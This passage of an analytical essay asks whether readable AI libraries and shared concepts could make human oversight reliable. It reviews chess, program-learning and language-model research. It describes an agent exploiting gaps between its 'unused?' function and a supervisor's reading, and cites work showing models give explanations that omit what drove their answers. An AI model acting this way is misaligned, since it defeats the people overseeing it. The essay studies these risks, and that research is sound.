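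Natural latents can accommodate some of this. The definition requires only that distant chunks of a particular system reveal the same temperature and are otherwise independent, so temperature can have a different microscopic basis in different systems. But someone has to choose chunks that are large enough to reveal the temperature and far enough apart to be independent. A learner that could observe only one molecule at a time would have much less use for the concept. So the critics are right that the theorems don't show which divisions of the world a learner will start with.

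The convergent abstraction hypothesis avoids this objection by allowing concepts to depend on the learner, but it has to specify how similar learners must be. Otherwise, any disagreement could be explained by saying the learners weren't similar enough, and no experiment could refute the hypothesis. Researchers could test it by keeping the tasks fixed, replacing a learner's primitives a few at a time, and measuring how much of the original library's savings remain. A merely convergent abstraction should disappear at some point during the replacement, while a natural one should remain even after all the original primitives are gone.

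## Whether oversight could rely on a shared vocabulary

Suppose an AI agent tidies a company's files. It has built a library of functions, and before it acts, it submits a plan for a person to approve:

```
(delete-all (filter unused? files))
```

The plan is short and readable, but a person can't judge it without knowing what `unused?` does. If it returns true for any file that nobody has opened in the past six months, the agent may delete last year's tax records. A supervisor who takes "unused" in its ordinary sense might approve the plan.

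If people and AI systems shared enough concepts, readable plans like this could make oversight much easier. The argument for relying on such a vocabulary has four premises:

1. A system's working concepts are stable, so training it again produces the same ones.
2. The concepts match ones that people already have, or people can learn them.
3. The match holds in unusual cases and under strong optimization.
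4. The concepts in the readable description are the ones that drive the system's behaviour.

A supervisor who reads only one system's library doesn't need the first premise, as long as that library doesn't change. A vocabulary that works across systems needs all four premises, and the last three have to hold for every system. Otherwise, a supervisor who has learned what `unused?` means in one agent may misread another agent's plan.

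### Stability across training runs

The chess program AlphaZero is a good test of the first premise because it learned by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained it several times with different seeds. They estimated the value of each piece to its neural network by predicting the network's forecast of the result from the difference in piece counts. Across three seeds, the values settled close to those chess players use, such as nine pawns for a queen.

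The researchers also used probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a human concept from a network's activations. The probes could predict many concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Shared training data can't explain these matches. But probes can find only the concepts that researchers look for, and most of the patterns that another method found in the later layers remained unexplained.

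A match can also weaken as a system improves. The chess engine Stockfish has a human-written formula for measuring threats. As AlphaZero trained, its activations at first predicted the formula's output increasingly well, then less well as AlphaZero grew stronger.

The runs disagreed about some moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. These are the probabilities that AlphaZero's network gave them before searching ahead:

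| Training run | Knight to f6 | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Two networks with the same concepts could still favor different moves when the options are nearly equal, so this split doesn't show that the concepts differed. But someone who had learned to predict the first run's moves would often be wrong about the second run's.

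The evidence for stability is weaker in language models. Paulo and Belrose found that most features from one seed had no match in another. A developer can keep an explicit library stable by copying it into the next version of a system. Concepts spread across a network's weights are harder to carry over, so supervisors would have to recheck their translations after each training run.

### Teaching people a machine's rules

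The second premise can hold even if people don't already have a machine's concepts, as long as they can learn them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes a standard for this that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A "strong" learner expresses what it has learned in symbols, as DreamCoder and Metagol do. An "ultra-strong" learner also teaches it to people, who then perform better than they could by studying the data alone.

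Invented predicates might help with teaching because they make programs shorter. For example, a program for great-grandparents takes 32 relational statements if it uses only "mother" and "father", but eight if it first defines "parent". Ute Schmid and colleagues tested this idea with 78 students who had studied logic programming. The students read programs for four family relations and answered seven questions about each. Some programs included an invented predicate for "parent", and both the programs and this predicate had meaningless names.

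The invented predicate didn't help in general. The strongest evidence of a benefit was a marginally significant improvement (p = 0.09) for great-grandparents, where the predicate saves the most. This improvement appeared only when "mother" and "father" also had meaningless names and the students answered the questions before trying to name the program.

Students who could say what a program meant did much better. On the recursive "ancestor" program, the 32 of the 78 students who named it correctly averaged 5.75 correct answers, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. But naming may result from understanding rather than cause it. Asking students to think of a name first didn't improve their answers, and *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) points out that meaningful names didn't consistently make people answer faster either.

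*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits Stephen Muggleton and colleagues with the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. They disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in an imaginary branch of chemistry and asked 22 students to work out the rule from examples. Only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven, which rose to 5.24 after they saw the four rules Metagol had learned. These rules apparently didn't include an invented predicate, since only three rules would be needed with an invented "parent" predicate. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a machine's rules, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can use its new concepts.

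Explanations can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these rules into written and visual explanations. They compared 29 people who saw the explanations with 29 who saw only examples and correct answers. The explanations helped people find wins in two moves (p = 0.028) but made them worse at finding wins in three (p = 0.005). They had no clear effect on wins in one move.

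Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". An explanation does harm if it is too complex to learn, and does no good if following it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly. They measure complexity by the number of programs a person might have to consider. In their game, each rule follows one of four templates and has three places for a predicate, with two predicates to choose from. That makes 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules, so there are 32<sup>n</sup> possible programs with n rules:

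| Rules | Possible programs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | about 1 million |
| 7 | about 34 billion |

The strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules. People's written answers suggested that most online volunteers could describe only about two of them, and a group of students about four. The researchers estimated these limits from the same experiment they used to test the theory, so the theory needs a new test. The student group was also very small, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. Still, the result matters for oversight because a supervisor who only partly understands a machine's rule may do worse than one who has never seen it.

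Having a language model write the explanation may not solve the problem. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that such explanations were not yet good enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a way of choosing what to ask about next.

### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero's concepts are patterns of activations, so people can't read them as rules. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught some of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, using only examples.

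The researchers first looked for reasons that AlphaZero might prefer one line of play to another. They compared the network's activations along its preferred line with those along worse lines, and searched for a vector v such that, at every step t,

v · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations on the worse line)

Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. They reversed the inequality for concepts that a player wants to avoid.

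They then filtered the results. For each vector, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's preferred move less than 20% of the time in positions with the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Some of the vectors probably applied to only one position, so this doesn't mean that people could never learn 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts. A second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games could explain them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

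The grandmasters first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next saw AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, then tried new puzzles with the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Second | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Third | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

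Together, the grandmasters' scores rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample was small and the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The study had no second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, which would have helped to test this. The researchers made that comparison only with the earlier versions of AlphaZero, and those trained on random positions improved much less.

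The grandmasters learned to choose better moves, but a supervisor also has to recognise a concept and predict what it will lead to. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. In another for the same concept, it advances a pawn in front of its own king. The researchers describe the concept as a way of exploiting weaknesses to improve the position of one's pieces, but they say this description may not capture it fully and that it isn't immediately clear what the examples have in common.

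### Naming learned functions

Library learners such as Stitch give their functions labels like `fn_42`, which don't help a supervisor. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to choose better names. The system finds shared functions in a set of programs with Stitch, then shows the language model examples of each function in use and prompts it for a name and a short description. For example, the model gave the name `vowel_regex` to a function that matches any of the letters a, e, i, o and u. It named the functions in sequence, so later names and descriptions could refer to earlier ones.

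To measure the effect of the names, the researchers had a language model solve tasks with and without them. These are the average success rates over three runs, without the additional systematic search that the full system uses:

| Tasks | No library | Unnamed functions | Named functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 76.1% | 53.2% | 62.9% |
| Answering questions about scenes | 88.7% | 85.8% | 88.0% |
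| Drawing | 32.1% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

Adding unnamed functions made the language model worse at all three kinds of task. Naming the functions recovered almost half of the loss in text editing and none of it in drawing. The gain from naming in the scene tasks was small compared with the variation between runs. These scores measure how well a language model uses the functions, so they don't show whether the names would help a person.

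Some of the names and descriptions were misleading. Two functions that draw polygons had names about moving and rotating in a loop, which described the code but not the result. The description of one also said that the side length doubles, when it stays the same. Grand and colleagues suggest that the language model had carried ideas over from earlier descriptions. The experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

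A name can be accurate for every example the model has seen and still mislead people. LILO's library defines a consonant as anything that isn't a vowel. That works for text containing only letters, but a function that replaces "consonants" will also replace digits and hyphens. Similarly, EC2's `maximum` function returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. A supervisor would know to look up the definition of a function called `fn_42`, but probably wouldn't check one called `maximum`.

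### Coining new words

An existing word may also bring the wrong associations. Schut and colleagues note that any description in ordinary language will make a concept sound like a familiar one, so a new concept may need a new term. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim base a general proposal on this idea in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*.

A language model stores each word or piece of a word as an embedding, a list of numbers that it uses in its calculations. To coin a word, the researchers add a new embedding and adjust only its numbers until including the word in a request has the intended effect. In their first demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of an answer and another made answers more varied.

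A later paper by Hewitt and colleagues, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), also trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers. The researchers asked the model what each word meant, then checked its explanation by putting it into a request in place of the word and measuring whether it had the same effect. This test is useful for any machine-written definition because it doesn't depend on whether the definition sounds plausible. The researchers also found "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that affected the model much as the new word did, though people would see no connection between them.

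These experiments mostly began with concepts that people had chosen, so they show that people can give a model a new word for a human idea. Teaching people a new word for a machine's idea is harder, and the chess study is closer to that goal even though it used no words. Coined words are also specific to one model because other models have different embeddings. To use a word in another model, researchers would have to train it again and check that it has the same effect.

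### Unusual cases and strong optimization

Image classifiers are the standard example of concepts that match human ones in ordinary cases but differ on inputs chosen to fool the classifier. A classifier may recognise apples about as well as people do, but an attacker can make it confidently label an apple as a toaster by adding noise that people barely notice.

A simplified classifier shows why this is possible. Suppose that its score for "toaster" is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and that each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 0.04, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction to raise the score, and the total increase is

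150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15

The two changes are equally hard to see, but the chosen one has almost 400 times the effect. Testing the classifier on ordinary pictures, or even on pictures with random noise, would not reveal the problem.

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to bring classifiers closer to human vision in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024). They gave a classifier several versions of each picture at different resolutions and combined the evidence from all of them. Attacks on it then tended to produce changes that people could recognise. For example, one attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes. This looked like evidence that the classifier had learned something closer to human concepts.

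Later that year, Jie Zhang and colleagues showed in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence was much weaker than it had seemed. Its randomness and its way of combining evidence had kept standard attacks from finding the best directions for an attack. Attacks adapted to the defence reduced the share of pictures it classified correctly from 62% to 11% on one standard dataset and from 48% to 14% on another. Recognisable changes in some attacks were therefore not enough to show that the concepts matched.

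Even without a human attacker, the file-tidying agent has an incentive to search for plans that delete as many files as possible if it is rewarded for freeing up space. Plans that exploit a gap between `unused?` and the supervisor's idea of "unused" would then do especially well. A function that matches the human concept for 99.9% of files could still be dangerous if the search concentrates on the other 0.1%.

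### Whether the concepts drive behaviour

The fourth premise is easiest to satisfy when an agent carries out its plan by running the code the supervisor has read. In that case, the code of `unused?` determines which files the agent deletes, whatever the function's name suggests. The code doesn't show why the agent chose this plan over another, because a neural network may have made that choice for reasons that aren't in the library.

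Successful probes aren't enough to show that a neural network uses a concept. McGrath and colleagues warn that their probes reveal correlations, not causes. For example, they could predict Stockfish's measure of "imbalance" from AlphaZero's early layers, but not from the last of the network's shared layers, and the measure hardly helped to predict how AlphaZero evaluated a position. The network apparently contained the information without making much use of it.

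Changing the activations is a stronger test. In an earlier version of their study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues pushed AlphaZero's activations towards the vector for a strategic theme, then gave it puzzles on that theme. This could increase the number it solved, especially when the vector had also identified the theme well in new positions. Such vectors can therefore influence AlphaZero's moves. But the test used themes that people had already labelled, and changing behaviour by pushing activations in some direction doesn't show that the same concept normally determines that behaviour.

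Language models can also describe their reasoning in ordinary words, but their descriptions may leave out what influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. A supervisor could understand every word of such an explanation and still not know why the model gave its answer.

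### An optimistic and a sceptical reading

An optimist can argue that supervisors don't need perfect agreement, because they can test a library before they rely on it. They can run each function on unusual inputs, correct misleading names and reject functions that people can't learn to predict. One round of checks would then serve every plan that uses the library. If checking a function took ten minutes, the 1,609 definitions in VeriBase's library would take about 270 hours. Ten systems that shared the library would need those checks only once, while ten systems with unrelated libraries of the same size would need about 2,700 hours of checking. AlphaZero's piece values also suggest that some basic concepts will be familiar even in systems that haven't learned from people.

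A sceptic can reply that small misunderstandings add up. If a plan depends on 30 functions, and a supervisor has an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding each one, the chance of at least one misunderstanding is about 26%. Optimization could make this worse by favouring plans that people misread. The most valuable concepts in a very capable system may also be the hardest to teach, so a rule limiting it to teachable ones could make it less capable. Developers would then be under pressure to relax the rule.

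The optimistic reading is more convincing for a single explicit library whose code the system actually runs, because supervisors can inspect and test that code even if no other system would have invented the same functions. It is less convincing for a common vocabulary of concepts inside neural networks, because researchers still have trouble identifying the concepts, let alone showing that two networks use them in the same way.

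Researchers could measure how much a readable library helps supervisors by planting harmful plans among the ordinary ones they review. Some of the harmful plans would use functions that have familiar names but behave badly only in rare cases. One group of supervisors would see only the names, a second would also see the definitions, and a third would see both, plus the results of tests on unusual inputs. A fourth group would see meaningless labels instead of names. If the first group approved more harmful plans than the fourth, the familiar names would be making oversight worse.
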